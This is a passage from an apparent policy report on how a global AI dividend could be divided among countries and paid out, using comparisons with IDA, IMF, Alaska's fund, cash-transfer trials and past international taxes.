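IDA's low income exponent makes more sense given that the Bank has already excluded most richer countries. The World Bank's *Resource management* gives the income threshold for the 2025 fiscal year as $1,335 per person. A country that rises above the threshold but still can't borrow on market terms keeps its access, though it must repay its loans sooner.

A cash dividend with a strict cut-off would be harsher. Suppose the formula uses *b* = 1 and excludes every country with an income above $5,000 per person. If income per person in the middle-income country rises from $4,950 to $5,050, each person earns an average of $100 more but loses a dividend of about $96. Its government would have good reason to dispute the new figure.

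Fabre and colleagues avoid this problem in the second of their two transfers, which shrinks as a country's income per person approaches a threshold of twice the world average, or roughly $27,000. If each country's weight is its population multiplied by the gap between its income per person and $27,000, the dividend in the example is $407 per person in the poor country, $345 in the middle-income country and $266 in the small one. An extra $100 of income per person then reduces the middle-income country's dividend by about $1.30 per person, and a country's dividend falls to zero by the time it reaches the threshold.

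A transfer of this kind can still make a big difference to very poor countries. Under the equal payment per person described earlier, the Democratic Republic of the Congo would gain 14.3% of its national income. The second transfer would raise that to 25.7%. India's gain would rise from 4.3% to 6.3%. China would move from a tiny gain to a tiny loss because its richest citizens would help fund the second transfer.

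The same difficulty would arise if negotiators measured need by how far behind a country is in AI. The UN report on financing AI capacity sorts states into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", according to Digital Watch. The tiers could help decide which countries get training and computing first. But if the annual dividend shrank with each higher tier, a government that built a data centre might move up a tier and lose money.

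### Very small and very large countries

An equal dividend per person would be worth almost nothing to the smallest states. At $4.30 per person, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would get $43,000, which might not cover the cost of accounting for it. A minimum payment would solve this cheaply. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group counts 42 small states, each with fewer than 1.5 million people. Guaranteeing each state $1 million a year would cost at most $42 million, or 0.2% of a $21.4 billion pool.

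IDA is more generous, giving each eligible country a base amount of about $20 million a year because running a lending programme has fixed costs however small the country is. For its 78 countries, that comes to about $1.6 billion a year, or 8% of the money allocated by the formula. Such a high minimum is hard to justify for a cash dividend, which has much lower fixed costs.

India raises the opposite problem. It has nearly 1.5 billion people, so under an equal dividend it would take about 29% of a pool shared among 5 billion people. Other recipients may demand a cap. If the treaty limited any country to 20%, each Indian would get about $2.90 and everyone else about $4.80. Indians' needs don't justify that difference, so the cap would be a concession to win the smaller states' support.

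The other recipients would gain even more if India became a payer. Their dividends would rise by about 41% once India stopped receiving one, so they would have a reason to argue that India's AI industry had reached the frontier. A fixed revenue threshold for payers, like the one described earlier, would make that hard to argue.

Some development banks favour small countries by putting an exponent below 1 on population. The Inter-American Development Bank uses 0.5 and the Asian Development Bank 0.6, while IDA uses 1. If income is ignored, an exponent of 0.5 in the example would pay $302 per person in the poor country, $603 in the middle-income country and $1,907 in the small one. A country could also get more money by splitting up. If the poor country became four states of 50 million people each, their combined weight would be double its original weight.

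The International Seabed Authority's draft formula shows how much this exponent matters. The first version shared mining royalties in proportion to population divided by income, the general rule with *b* = 1, and gave India 27.7%. The version the Authority's analysis favoured takes the square root of that quantity, which puts an exponent of 0.5 on both population and income, and cuts India's share to 7.2%. Somalia, with a recorded income of $107 per person, gets 3.2%, so a Somali receives about 40 times as much as an Indian. If Somalia's true income were $500, its share should be about 1.5%. The Authority considers the second version the most equal, but it compared the shares of states rather than the amounts people would get. It also found that a stronger preference for low incomes created more losers than winners. In July the Authority was still debating whether to pay states directly.

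### Dividing by economic size or by population

The IMF has distributed far more money by formula than IDA, though with a different aim. In August 2021 it created $650 billion of special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that governments can exchange for dollars or other major currencies. Each member received SDRs in proportion to its quota, which also sets most of its votes and its contribution to the IMF. The IMF's *2021 General SDR Allocation* lists 79.5 billion SDRs for the United States and 12.6 billion for India, or about $340 per American and $13 per Indian.

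In the general rule, that pattern corresponds to a *b* of about −1, because it gives more to people in richer countries. With *b* = −1, the rule would pay $200 per person in the example's poor country, $1,000 in the middle-income country and $2,000 in the small one. This makes some sense for reserves, since a bigger economy needs more of them to get through a crisis, but little sense for a dividend. Even if the frontier states were left out, the richer recipients would still get the most.

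The IMF's 2021 allocation of $650 billion in SDRs helped some poor countries. Low-income countries received about $21 billion of it, but for some this was as much as 6% of national output, according to The National's *IMF says its 2021 allocation of 650bn in funds helped global economic recovery* (2023).

The IMF's quota formula gives 50% of the weight to the size of a country's economy, 30% to its openness to trade and finance, 15% to how much its international flows vary, and 5% to its reserves. It then raises the result to the power 0.95, which slightly favours smaller economies. Actual quotas differ from the formula's results because members negotiate them. China received 6.4% of the SDRs in 2021, when it produced more than a sixth of world output.

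IMF members agreed on this formula in 2008, and changing any member's quota takes 85% of the votes. The United States has 17.42% of the quotas and 16.49% of the votes, enough to block a change, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota Increase*. That increase would raise every quota by the same percentage, without changing the shares. In April, IMF (2026) reported that members had agreed to work on a new formula. An AI treaty could avoid such a deadlock by updating the data automatically every year and requiring a vote only to change the formula.

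The *Global Justice Report* (Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fund with *b* = 0, which would pay every country, rich or poor, the same amount per person. The Global Justice Project expects this dividend to peak at about €1,900 per person between 2030 and 2040. Over the rest of the century, it would average 8.8% of output in Sub-Saharan Africa and 2.2% in North America and Oceania, so an equal payment would still be much larger relative to income in poor countries.

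Equal payments close gaps slowly. Education spending per person in North America and Oceania is now about 20 times the level in Sub-Saharan Africa. In the project's forecast, it is still almost three times as high in 2050, even with a dividend hundreds of times larger than today's AI industry could fund.

The Global Justice formula is the hardest of the four to manipulate because population is the only number a government could falsify. The project would weaken that advantage by attaching conditions on emissions, health, education and inequality, since a government at risk of losing its dividend would have a reason to misreport those too.

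| Formula | Payment to a person in a country with half the income | Easiest number to manipulate | Sudden cut-off | Updating | Very large countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | 9% more | Government rating | Income threshold, softened for countries that can't borrow on market terms | Yearly | 7% cap for some countries |
| IMF special drawing rights | About half as much | National accounts, though members negotiate the final quotas | None | Rare, needs 85% of votes | Share follows the economy |
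| Seabed Authority draft | 41% more | Income | None | Not settled | Much less per person |
| Global Justice Report | The same | Population | None | Follows population figures | Full share per person |

For a pool that pays a few dollars per person, an equal dividend with a small minimum is probably the best choice. A higher *b* would change payments in the poorest countries by only a dollar or two per person, and negotiators would spend years arguing over the income figures. The case for a higher *b* is stronger if the pool grows.

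### When need and bargaining power conflict

All these formulas leave out what a country could do if it refused to sign. A frontier state may want a recipient to give up its own AI programme, and the recipient will ask for more than its formula share in return.

Suppose that only the middle-income country in the example could build frontier AI, and that it demands $30 billion not to. With *b* = 1, it would get $4.75 billion. Negotiators could raise its payment to $30 billion by multiplying its weight by 8.6. The poor country's payment would then drop from $95 billion to $69.8 billion, a loss of $126 per person, so the poorest people in the scheme would fund the restraint that the frontier states wanted.

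The obvious remedy is to keep two pools, one that follows need and one that pays for restraint. The table tests two versions.

| Arrangement | Poor country | Middle-income country | Small country |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool of $100bn, divided by need | $95.0bn | $4.8bn | $0.2bn |
| One pool of $100bn, with extra weight for restraint | $69.8bn | $30.0bn | $0.2bn |
| $73.5bn for need and $26.5bn for restraint | $69.8bn | $30.0bn | $0.2bn |
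| $100bn for need and $25.2bn more for restraint | $95.0bn | $30.0bn | $0.2bn |

Dividing the same $100 billion into two pools only shows everyone how much restraint costs. The poor country is protected only if the frontier states fund the need pool first and pay the other $25.2 billion themselves.

They may also neglect the need pool in later years because they get less from it. IDA's history suggests that special-purpose money tends to grow faster than money under a general formula. In the funding round that began in 2008, the formula governed 91.5% of IDA's resources. That share has since fallen to 58.1% because donors added separate funding for conflict, crises, regional projects and private investment, although the amount under the formula rose from $41.1 billion to $58.1 billion.

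A matching rule would link the two pools. The treaty could require frontier states to put $4 into the need pool for every $1 they pay for restraint, which is close to the ratio in the last row. Each dollar for restraint would then cost them $5, so they might prefer to make private deals outside the treaty. A lower ratio would protect recipients less but be easier to enforce.

The restraint pool has its own data problem because the fund must estimate what a country would have built. A government could announce an ambitious AI programme just to be paid for cancelling it. Carbon credits for protecting forests had a similar problem. Thales West and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the projects they studied had not significantly reduced deforestation, largely because the projects had overstated how much forest people would otherwise have cleared. An AI fund could limit such exaggeration by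 counting only chips and engineers in place before talks began. But a country that had started early would then collect more than one that had held back voluntarily.

A smaller bonus may be enough for commitments that cost little, such as reporting chip imports or checking for smuggling. Since July 2025, IDA has added 10% to the formula allocation of countries that carry out agreed debt reforms, an incentive the World Bank considers sufficient. Before that, it withheld money from countries that didn't carry them out. In the 2023 fiscal year it withheld 498 million SDRs from six countries, and a year later it returned 486 million as countries caught up.

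The same bonus would not persuade a country to give up a serious AI programme. If every country in the example could earn 10% extra weight by signing, the middle-income country would lose about $400 million by refusing, a small fraction of the $25.2 billion it wants. But countries with no AI industry could also earn the bonus, so unlike a large restraint payment, it would not put the poorest recipients last.

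## Paying governments, individuals or an invested fund

A dividend formula sets each country's share, but negotiators still have to decide who in the country gets the money. The pool could pay the treasury, send cash to residents, or invest the revenue and pay out only the earnings.

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state of about 45,000 people, combines all three. Under a treaty that also covers defence, the United States supports the government's budget and has put money into a trust fund. In November 2025 the government began using the fund to pay every resident citizen about $200 a quarter, as Johnson reports in *Marshall Islands abuzz over ‘UBI’*. The payments cost about $30 million a year, according to RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*. That is about 2.3% of the trust fund, which holds about $1.3 billion (IMF 2025). The fund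 could probably sustain these withdrawals if the government took out nothing else.

The IMF still wants the government to replace the scheme with payments to the neediest. The Lowy Institute puts the scheme's cost at more than 8% of national output, and the IMF staff's *Mission Concluding Statement* (2025) warns against shifting spending away from capital investment. Even when the money comes from abroad, cash payments leave less for projects such as sea walls.

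### A global dividend

Yelizarova proposes paying individuals through a global fund that would hold wealth from AI on behalf of humanity. Each person would have a legal right to a share, paid regularly. Payments would start in the poorest communities and spread as the fund grew. The money might come from shares in AI companies, taxes, or large firms that automate much of their workforce, but the proposal doesn't set a rate or a payment size.

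Yelizarova contrasts Alaska's dividend, which politicians can reduce when the budget is tight, with one protected by tribal law. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American tribe, pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue and keeps children's shares in trust until they grow up. When Russia privatised state companies in the 1990s, the government gave citizens vouchers for shares, and many people who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers. A global dividend would face the same danger if poor people could sell their future payments.

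When the pool is small, paying the poorest first allows much larger payments. If 5 billion people share $20 billion a year, each gets $4. The same money could pay $550, the sum a charity has tested in Malawi, to 36 million people. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, so paying each of them once would take about 19 years, not counting delivery costs.

A country can pay larger sums to fewer people without changing the shares between countries. A country of 50 million people that received $4 per person would have $200 million, enough to pay $550 each to about 360,000 people a year. It could choose the first villages by lottery and pay the others in later years.

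### What large cash payments do

*Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combined 115 studies of 72 cash programmes in 34 low- and middle-income countries. Recipients ate better, earned more, owned more and were more likely to work. Most studies followed people for one to four years, so they provide little evidence about a permanent dividend.

Crosta and colleagues also found that people invest more of a lump sum and consume more of a regular payment. Evidence from an experiment in Kenya is consistent with this. In *Universal Basic Income*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) compared a long-term basic income with a lump sum and with a shorter series of small payments. The lump sum helped the local economy at least as much as the long-term income did. The short series helped noticeably less, although it had delivered the same amount of money by the time the effects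 were measured. People with the long-term income did not work less overall, but some left wage jobs to work for themselves.

The timing of a payment can matter even more than its size. In another Kenyan trial, GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, paid $1,000 by mobile phone to more than 10,500 households. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, found 48% fewer infant deaths. Women worked about half as many hours around the time of birth, and hospital deliveries rose by 45%. The effect on deaths faded quickly if the cash came more than three months from the birth. An annual dividend paid on a fixed date would miss many births, so a scheme with enough money should let pregnant women draw their payments early.

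These trials reached small parts of a national economy. GiveDirectly went further in Khongoni, a sub-district of Malawi, where it paid every adult $550. The payments together roughly equalled a year of local output. GiveDirectly's *Can cash accelerate the end of extreme poverty?* (2025) reports that prices rose about 1% more than in surrounding areas, and that the difference was gone after five months. The share of adults above the poverty line rose from 36% to 79% in a year. Those shares come from the charity's own before-and-after surveys, and the 79% falls to 65% without the estimated value of durable goods such as new roofs.

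Khongoni could absorb the money partly because people could shop in the capital nearby. A whole country has no equivalent market nearby, though it can import more. When Iran introduced a national cash transfer worth 29% of median family income in 2011, inflation soon eroded it, as Berman (2018) notes. Iran was cutting energy subsidies at the same time, which also pushed up prices.

A second Malawian programme should provide better evidence. It is due to enrol about 120,000 households by the end of this year, according to GiveDirectly's *We know cash transfers improve lives. Can they transform entire economies?* (2026). The cash will equal about 85% of local output in the areas that receive it. *The General Equilibrium Effects of Large Universal Cash Transfers in Malawi* (Egger, Henning and colleagues, July 2026) describes how the researchers will measure the effects on households over the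 first two years.

None of this is evidence for a dividend of $4 a year, which is less than a hundredth of the amounts in these trials.

### Getting cash to people

To pay people directly, the fund needs a list of recipients, a way to get money to them and a way to stop anyone collecting twice. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity and that about 1.3 billion adults have no account with a bank or mobile-money company. Fingerprint or iris scans can catch duplicates among people without papers, but a repressive government could misuse the database.

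Fees can noticeably reduce a small payment. If sending and withdrawing the money costs 50 cents, the fee takes 12% of a $4.30 dividend but less than 0.1% of a $550 payment. Paying five years of the $4.30 dividend at once would cut the loss to about 2%.

The Marshall Islands lets people receive their universal income by cheque, by bank deposit or in a digital wallet that works without a bank account, according to RNZ's *Marshall Islands introduces world's first crypto-based universal income scheme*. The wallet helps on remote atolls and holds a digital token backed by US government bonds. But the IMF worries that the largely untested token could weaken controls on illicit money. Only one foreign bank, known as a correspondent bank, still handles the country's payments to and from abroad, and the IMF warns that losing it could disrupt trade and remittances.

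Some people live where their government can't pay them. The International Committee of the Red Cross estimates that about 200 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest. Paying them is difficult but possible. In Yemen, UNICEF used World Bank money and a pre-war list of welfare recipients to pay more than a million poor households on both sides of the front line. An armed group can still tax the recipients or demand changes to the list.

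No charity has paid 36 million people in a year. GiveDirectly has reached about 1.6 million people in eight countries, according to J-PAL's *Giving directly to support poor households*. Payments on the larger scale would almost certainly require government systems such as India's, which already sends benefits to hundreds of millions of bank accounts.

### Spending the money or investing it

Suppose the levy raises $20 billion a year for ten years and a fund invests all of it. If the fund receives *C* at the end of each year and earns a return *r* above inflation, after *n* years it holds

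*C* × ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1) / *r*

At a return of 5%, that comes to $252 billion after ten years. The fund then pays out 4% of its value each year and still earns 5%, so the payments grow by 1% a year. The table gives the payment per person for 5 billion people, in constant prices.

| Year | Share the money at once | Invest for ten years, then pay out 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Each of years 1 to 10 | $4.00 | $0 |
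| Year 11, if the levy has ended | $0 | $2.01 |
| Year 30, if the levy has ended | $0 | $2.43 |
| Year 11, if the levy continues | $4.00 | $2.01 |
| Year 30, if the levy continues | $4.00 | $5.76 |

If the levy ends after ten years, people paid through an invested fund will not have received as much in total as people paid directly until year 29. Many of the poorest need the money sooner, and a family that uses the cash to repay a loan at 30% interest gets a much better return than the fund would. Investing makes more sense if the AI boom may be short, or if the worst job losses are still to come.

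The return is uncertain too. If the fund earned 3% instead of 5%, it would reach only $229 billion, and a 4% payout would shrink it by 1% a year. Alaska's oil fund pays out 5%, so it has to earn 5% plus inflation. It earned 7.93% a year over the five years to June 2023, below its target of 8.91%, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year* (2023). It beat its target over the ten years to June 2025. An AI fund should probably hold few shares in AI companies, because otherwise its value would fall just when the levy raised less.

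Alaska steadies the payout from its Permanent Fund by drawing 5% of the fund's average value over five past years. The fund lost about 7% of its value in the 2022 fiscal year, but figures in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund* show that the annual draw has not fallen since the rule took effect.

Averaging also works for a levy without a permanent fund. The pool can pay out each year's revenue in five equal yearly instalments. If revenue has been $20 billion a year and then halves, payments fall by $2 billion a year for five years until they reach $10 billion, which gives recipients time to adjust. The pool can't run out of money, because it only pays out what it has already received. The drawback is that payments start low, at only $4 billion in the first year.

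### Alaska's dividend

Alaskan voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976, and the state constitution requires at least a quarter of mineral royalties to go into it. The state can't spend the fund's principal, but it can spend the earnings. Since 1982 it has used some of them to pay nearly every resident an equal annual dividend.

A formula once set the amount of Alaska's dividend, but lawmakers abandoned it within the past decade because they considered it unaffordable. They now settle the dividend in budget negotiations. In 2025 each resident got $1,000, while the formula would have given about $3,800, according to *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (Bohrer, 2025). More than 600,000 people were due to receive the dividend, so it took about a sixth of the $3.8 billion that the state drew from the fund that year. Much of the rest pays for public services.

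Alaska legislators argued over the dividend again this year. A House committee backed roughly $3,800, while Senate leaders held out for $1,000, according to KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). Residents got $1,200, including $200 for energy costs.

Alaskans have no legal right to a larger dividend than the state budget provides. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for dividends. The state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later, ruling that spending from the fund's income goes through the ordinary budget, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017). A treaty that protected only an AI fund's capital would leave recipients in the same position.

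*A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) estimates that the dividend cut the number of Alaskans below the US poverty line by 20–40%. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans, the poverty rate fell from 28% to less than 22%. The effect has weakened since 2000 as inflation has outpaced the payments.

Economists disagree slightly about whether Alaska's dividend affects work. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states and found no effect on employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (2022) used changes in the dividend's size and estimated that an extra $1,000 per person shrinks the labour market by 0.8% over a year. Both effects are small, but the dividend is also small compared with an Alaskan wage, and neither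 study shows how people would respond to a payment they could live on.

### Paying the treasury

A government can buy things that individuals can't, such as roads, vaccination campaigns and a power grid. This advantage is greatest when the pool is small. A health ministry can make good use of $200 million, but the same money paid out at $4 per person would change little for each recipient.

The main worry about paying governments is that the money won't reach the ministry. Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers found in 2022 that when the World Bank paid aid to very aid-dependent countries, their deposits in offshore havens rose by about 7.5% of the aid. Money can also be wasted at home. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found in 2013 that Brazilian towns with offshore oil royalties reported much higher spending, but their housing, schools and health services improved little.

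A government that relies on outside money may also have less reason to answer to taxpayers. Researchers disagree about how far this happens. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time and reported in 2011 that oil did not make them less democratic. Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, has proposed that oil states pay their revenue to citizens and tax part of it back, which gives people a reason to watch how the government spends it.

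A large inflow can also harm exporters by raising the value of the local currency. At 130 shillings to the dollar, a Kenyan flower grower who sells $100 of roses and has costs of 12,000 shillings would make a profit of 1,000 shillings. If the government exchanged so many dollars for shillings that the rate fell to 117, the same sale would lose 300 shillings.

Paying individuals doesn't avoid this problem, because they exchange the dollars too. *Cash Transfers in Developing Countries* (Mendes, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a model built from data on a Malawian cash trial. It finds that transfers can strengthen a country's currency in real terms and crowd out exports when the country restricts capital flows. A treasury can limit the damage by spending the dollars on imported equipment or keeping some of them invested abroad.

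The danger is slight at the likely size of an AI dividend. In a country with an income of $1,000 per person, a dividend of $4.30 per person is 0.4% of national output. The danger would be a serious concern with transfers as large as those Fabre and colleagues propose.

These risks don't settle whether outsiders may bypass a government. Dennis and colleagues note that people may legitimately object if external bodies decide how to allocate money within a country, especially when the sums are large, but they add that paying through governments raises concerns about transparency and political interference. The objection to outside control is strongest when the payment is a price or compensation for lost taxes. A state that has given up an AI programme has earned the money, so the buyer has no right to direct how it is spent. If the claim instead belongs to each person as a share of a common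 inheritance, the government is at most a trustee, and residents can fairly ask to be paid directly.

A reasonable default is to pay the treasury and require it to publish what it receives, as many governments already do for oil and mining revenue. Publication lets citizens ask where the money went without giving foreigners a say in the budget. A government could still pass its share on as cash, and the case for doing so would be stronger with a larger pool.

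The default of paying governments fails where the payers don't recognise the government. In 2022 the United States moved $3.5 billion of Afghanistan's central bank reserves to a foundation in Switzerland rather than release it to the Taliban. An AI treaty would need to specify in advance who can withhold a country's share and how its residents could still benefit. Otherwise, a frontier state could withhold money in the same way from any government it disliked.

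## Getting the paying states to agree

Every design so far assumes that frontier states will pay, but none of these states has agreed to. The sum would be a minor obstacle for the United States at first. A payment of $5 billion a year is about 0.1% of federal revenue, or roughly $15 per American. The bigger obstacle is that most of the money would go to foreigners, while the costs would fall on well-organised groups at home.

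### What a frontier government gains and loses

In return for paying, the United States might get help catching chip smugglers, wider acceptance of safety rules, or a promise from other countries to drop their taxes on American technology companies. It would lose revenue, and if China stayed out, American developers might bear a cost that their main rivals avoided. The gains are also less certain than the payments, so a government that values full cooperation at $8 billion a year but sees only a 50% chance of getting it should pay no more than $4 billion a year.

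The companies are the most likely opponents. If five of them had to cover a $5 billion payment, each would owe $1 billion on average and could easily justify spending tens of millions on lobbying against it. The 5 billion people who would each gain a dollar can't vote in American elections. The industry already campaigns against foreign taxes. When Canada withdrew its tax on digital services, CCIA, an American technology lobby group, said seven European countries should do the same.

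Companies might accept one predictable charge if it replaced dozens of national ones. According to Tax Justice Network's *The last chance* (2026), the OECD's tax talks began this way, with American multinationals wanting protection from a patchwork of digital taxes. The companies later realised that tariff threats might remove those taxes without any replacement.

The US Senate is another obstacle. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block it. An ordinary law is easier to pass, but a later Congress can repeal it.

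Voters are harder to predict. Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* that Republicans did badly in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which voters showed considerable hostility to data centres. That anger could help a politician who wanted to tax AI, but Americans would expect to receive the money themselves. President Trump has encouraged communities to bargain for payments from data-centre builders. By his account, builders in Louisiana pay teachers $50,000 to get a project approved, and residents elsewhere get $10,000 each. These communities have leverage because they can refuse a site, which most recipient states cannot do in any comparable way.

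### American plans to share AI wealth with Americans

The leading American proposals of 2026 would share AI wealth only within the United States. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would automatically give Americans a stake in AI companies. Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, proposed a dividend to insure workers against losing their jobs to AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a government fund that would hold AI companies' stock for the benefit of all Americans.

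Schena (2026) reports in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June said the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to such a fund. The result shows support for taking a large share of the industry's wealth, but the question wasn't about sharing it with other countries.

If a fund of this kind paid out $100 billion a year, each of about 340 million Americans would get $294. If Congress sent a tenth of the money abroad, each American would lose $29 and each of the 5 billion residents of recipient states would gain $2. Opponents could campaign against the transfer by citing only the $29 loss.

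Trump's plan to tax AI companies is meant to keep their investment in the United States. At a press conference on 20 November, he said that companies could build data centres abroad, "but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them if they do it". In *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, Stan (2026) found no White House release from that day setting out a policy. Trump gave no rate, tax base or starting date and admitted he had not yet told his officials. His one example was a planned investment in Finland, where Google had announced a €13 billion project in September.

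It is also unclear whether the tax would cover data centres that American companies only lease (Information Age, *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat*, 2026). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, replied that American companies have good reason to keep some infrastructure outside the United States, since having it all in one place makes it vulnerable. If the tax took effect, the revenue would presumably go to the US Treasury, and countries hoping to host data centres would lose the investment.

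### What happened to earlier international charges

No government has put an AI levy of this kind to a vote, so the best evidence comes from other attempts to tax American companies or to fund a common purpose.

| Measure | Terms | What governments did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital services tax | 3% of large companies' digital revenue in Canada, back to 2022 | Canada gave it up in June 2025 after the US broke off trade talks | Repealed in March 2026 |
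| Global minimum tax | 15% in each country where a large group earns profits | The G7 agreed to exempt American groups in June 2025, and the OECD forum followed in January 2026 | In force, with the exemption |
| Shipping emissions charge | A limit on fuel emissions and a price for exceeding it | Governments approved it in April 2025 and postponed adoption that October | Postponed again, with talks on a new text due in April 2027 |
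| UN Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion to start | A UN report in July 2025 set out ways to pay for it | The report's options are all voluntary |

Digital services taxes take a percentage of the revenue that large technology companies earn from a country's users. Canada's tax applied to companies with worldwide revenue above about US$820 million and Canadian digital revenue above US$14.7 million, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *3% to none*. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that withdrawing the tax would support talks with the United States towards a trade deal by 21 July 2025. The two countries did not reach a deal by that date, and on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods to 35%. Parliament approved the repeal eight months later, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026).

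Other governments have also given way. India ended its tax on digital advertising, and Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries agreed not to tax American social media platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026). PwC's *State of play of DSTs and other similar measures* adds New Zealand, Pakistan and Brazil to the countries that reconsidered or reversed their plans in 2025. Britain and France have kept their taxes, each of which raised about $1.1 billion in 2024, according to CTV News' *Canada U-turn leaves Europe in the lurch on US tech taxes*.

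On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened any country that imposed a digital services tax with an immediate 100% tariff on all its exports to the United States. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* reports that the tariff would override existing trade agreements.

"Immediate" may be an exaggeration. Earlier this year the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The administration has since relied on Section 301 of the Trade Act, which requires an investigation first. In a recent case against 60 economies, the US trade office took about four and a half months from opening the investigation to charging the tariff, by the dates in Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026). Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in April that some actions on digital taxes were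 already in draft, according to Hubacker's *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says* (2026), but in August these taxes were still only a possible future target.

Poland shows how a threat can slow a government without stopping it. The digital affairs minister said in July that work on a digital tax of up to 3% would continue, as Trela (2026) reports in *Polska nie wycofa się z podatku cyfrowego*. By mid-August, Prime Minister Donald Tusk was saying the government was still analysing the decision, according to Interia Biznes' *Rząd dalej zastanawia się nad podatkiem cyfrowym*.

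Threats of retaliation can work even if the United States rarely carries them out. Suppose a tax would raise $500 million a year for a country and retaliation would cost it $5 billion. The tax is worth having only if the chance of retaliation is below 10%.

Congress won the American exemption from the minimum tax by threatening new taxes on foreign companies. In 2025 Republicans added a clause called Section 899 to their main budget bill. It would have let the United States tax companies from countries that, in its view, taxed American multinationals unfairly. Congress removed the clause after the G7 countries agreed to the exemption.

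Under the exemption, a low-tax country can still collect the top-up to 15% from an American group that books profits there. If that country chooses not to, other countries can no longer collect the top-up instead.

The Dutch government expects the exemption to cost it about €120 million of the €466 million it had hoped to raise, according to Tax Justice Network. Poor countries had much less to lose, because only 0.2% of the profits covered by the minimum tax are in low-income countries, according to OECD data cited by South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries that opposes the OECD plan. Rich countries gave up their own revenue to avoid a fight with Washington, so they probably wouldn't risk one over a fund for other people.

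The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, came closest to a global levy. Ships that exceeded a limit on the emissions from their fuel would have paid $100 or $380 per tonne of the excess, depending on how far they exceeded it. A fund would have used part of the money to reward cleaner ships.

Governments approved the plan by 63 votes to 16 in April 2025, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. Before the final vote, due in October, the Trump administration threatened the plan's supporters with retaliation. Singapore moved to delay the decision, Saudi Arabia asked for a vote, and the motion passed by 57 to 49, according to Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell. Excluding abstentions, 80% of votes in April supported the plan, but only 46% in October opposed the delay.

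In May 2026 the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said the talks were "back on track", and the IMO planned to resume the postponed session on 4 December. Neither the session nor a vote took place that day. Dominguez said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to write and enforce the rules later, according to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*.

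Governments at the UN shipping talks agreed on an outline that weakens the proposed climate rules, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The new rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. The United States rejects any compulsory carbon price and proposes a voluntary reward scheme that would also cover liquefied natural gas, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

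The charge would have fallen on ships from many countries, and the United States had one vote among more than a hundred. In an AI scheme, the United States would be the largest payer, so if a majority outvoted it and it refused to pay, the scheme would lose most of its revenue.

A UN advisory body recommended a Global Fund for AI in September 2024. That same month, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which asked the Secretary-General to report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity, so compulsory financing was outside the report's scope.

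Their report proposes a fund that would rely mainly on gifts from governments and philanthropies, according to Digital Watch. Donors would sit on its steering committee alongside UN bodies and representatives of the beneficiaries. The report also suggests debt forgiveness for countries that commit to building AI capacity, and bonds that would let a fund spend future pledges early. Investors in those bonds would lend only as much as they trusted donors to pay.

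### What China offers

China presents its support for AI in poorer countries as voluntary cooperation. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by China, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, but the resolution doesn't oblige any state to pay. That September, China promised in an action plan to hold ten training workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host its headquarters in Shanghai. None of these initiatives committed China to sharing its AI revenue.

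Climate finance suggests that China would resist an obligation to pay. Under the goal governments adopted in 2024, developed countries take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, while developing countries, including China, contribute only if they choose to. A similar rule for AI would leave the United States paying alone, and the Senate seems very unlikely to agree to that.

The US and Chinese governments are at least talking about AI. After a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to work on "joint guard rails", but gave no details. If those talks produce an agreement that needs other countries' help, it could include payment.

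### What the public supports

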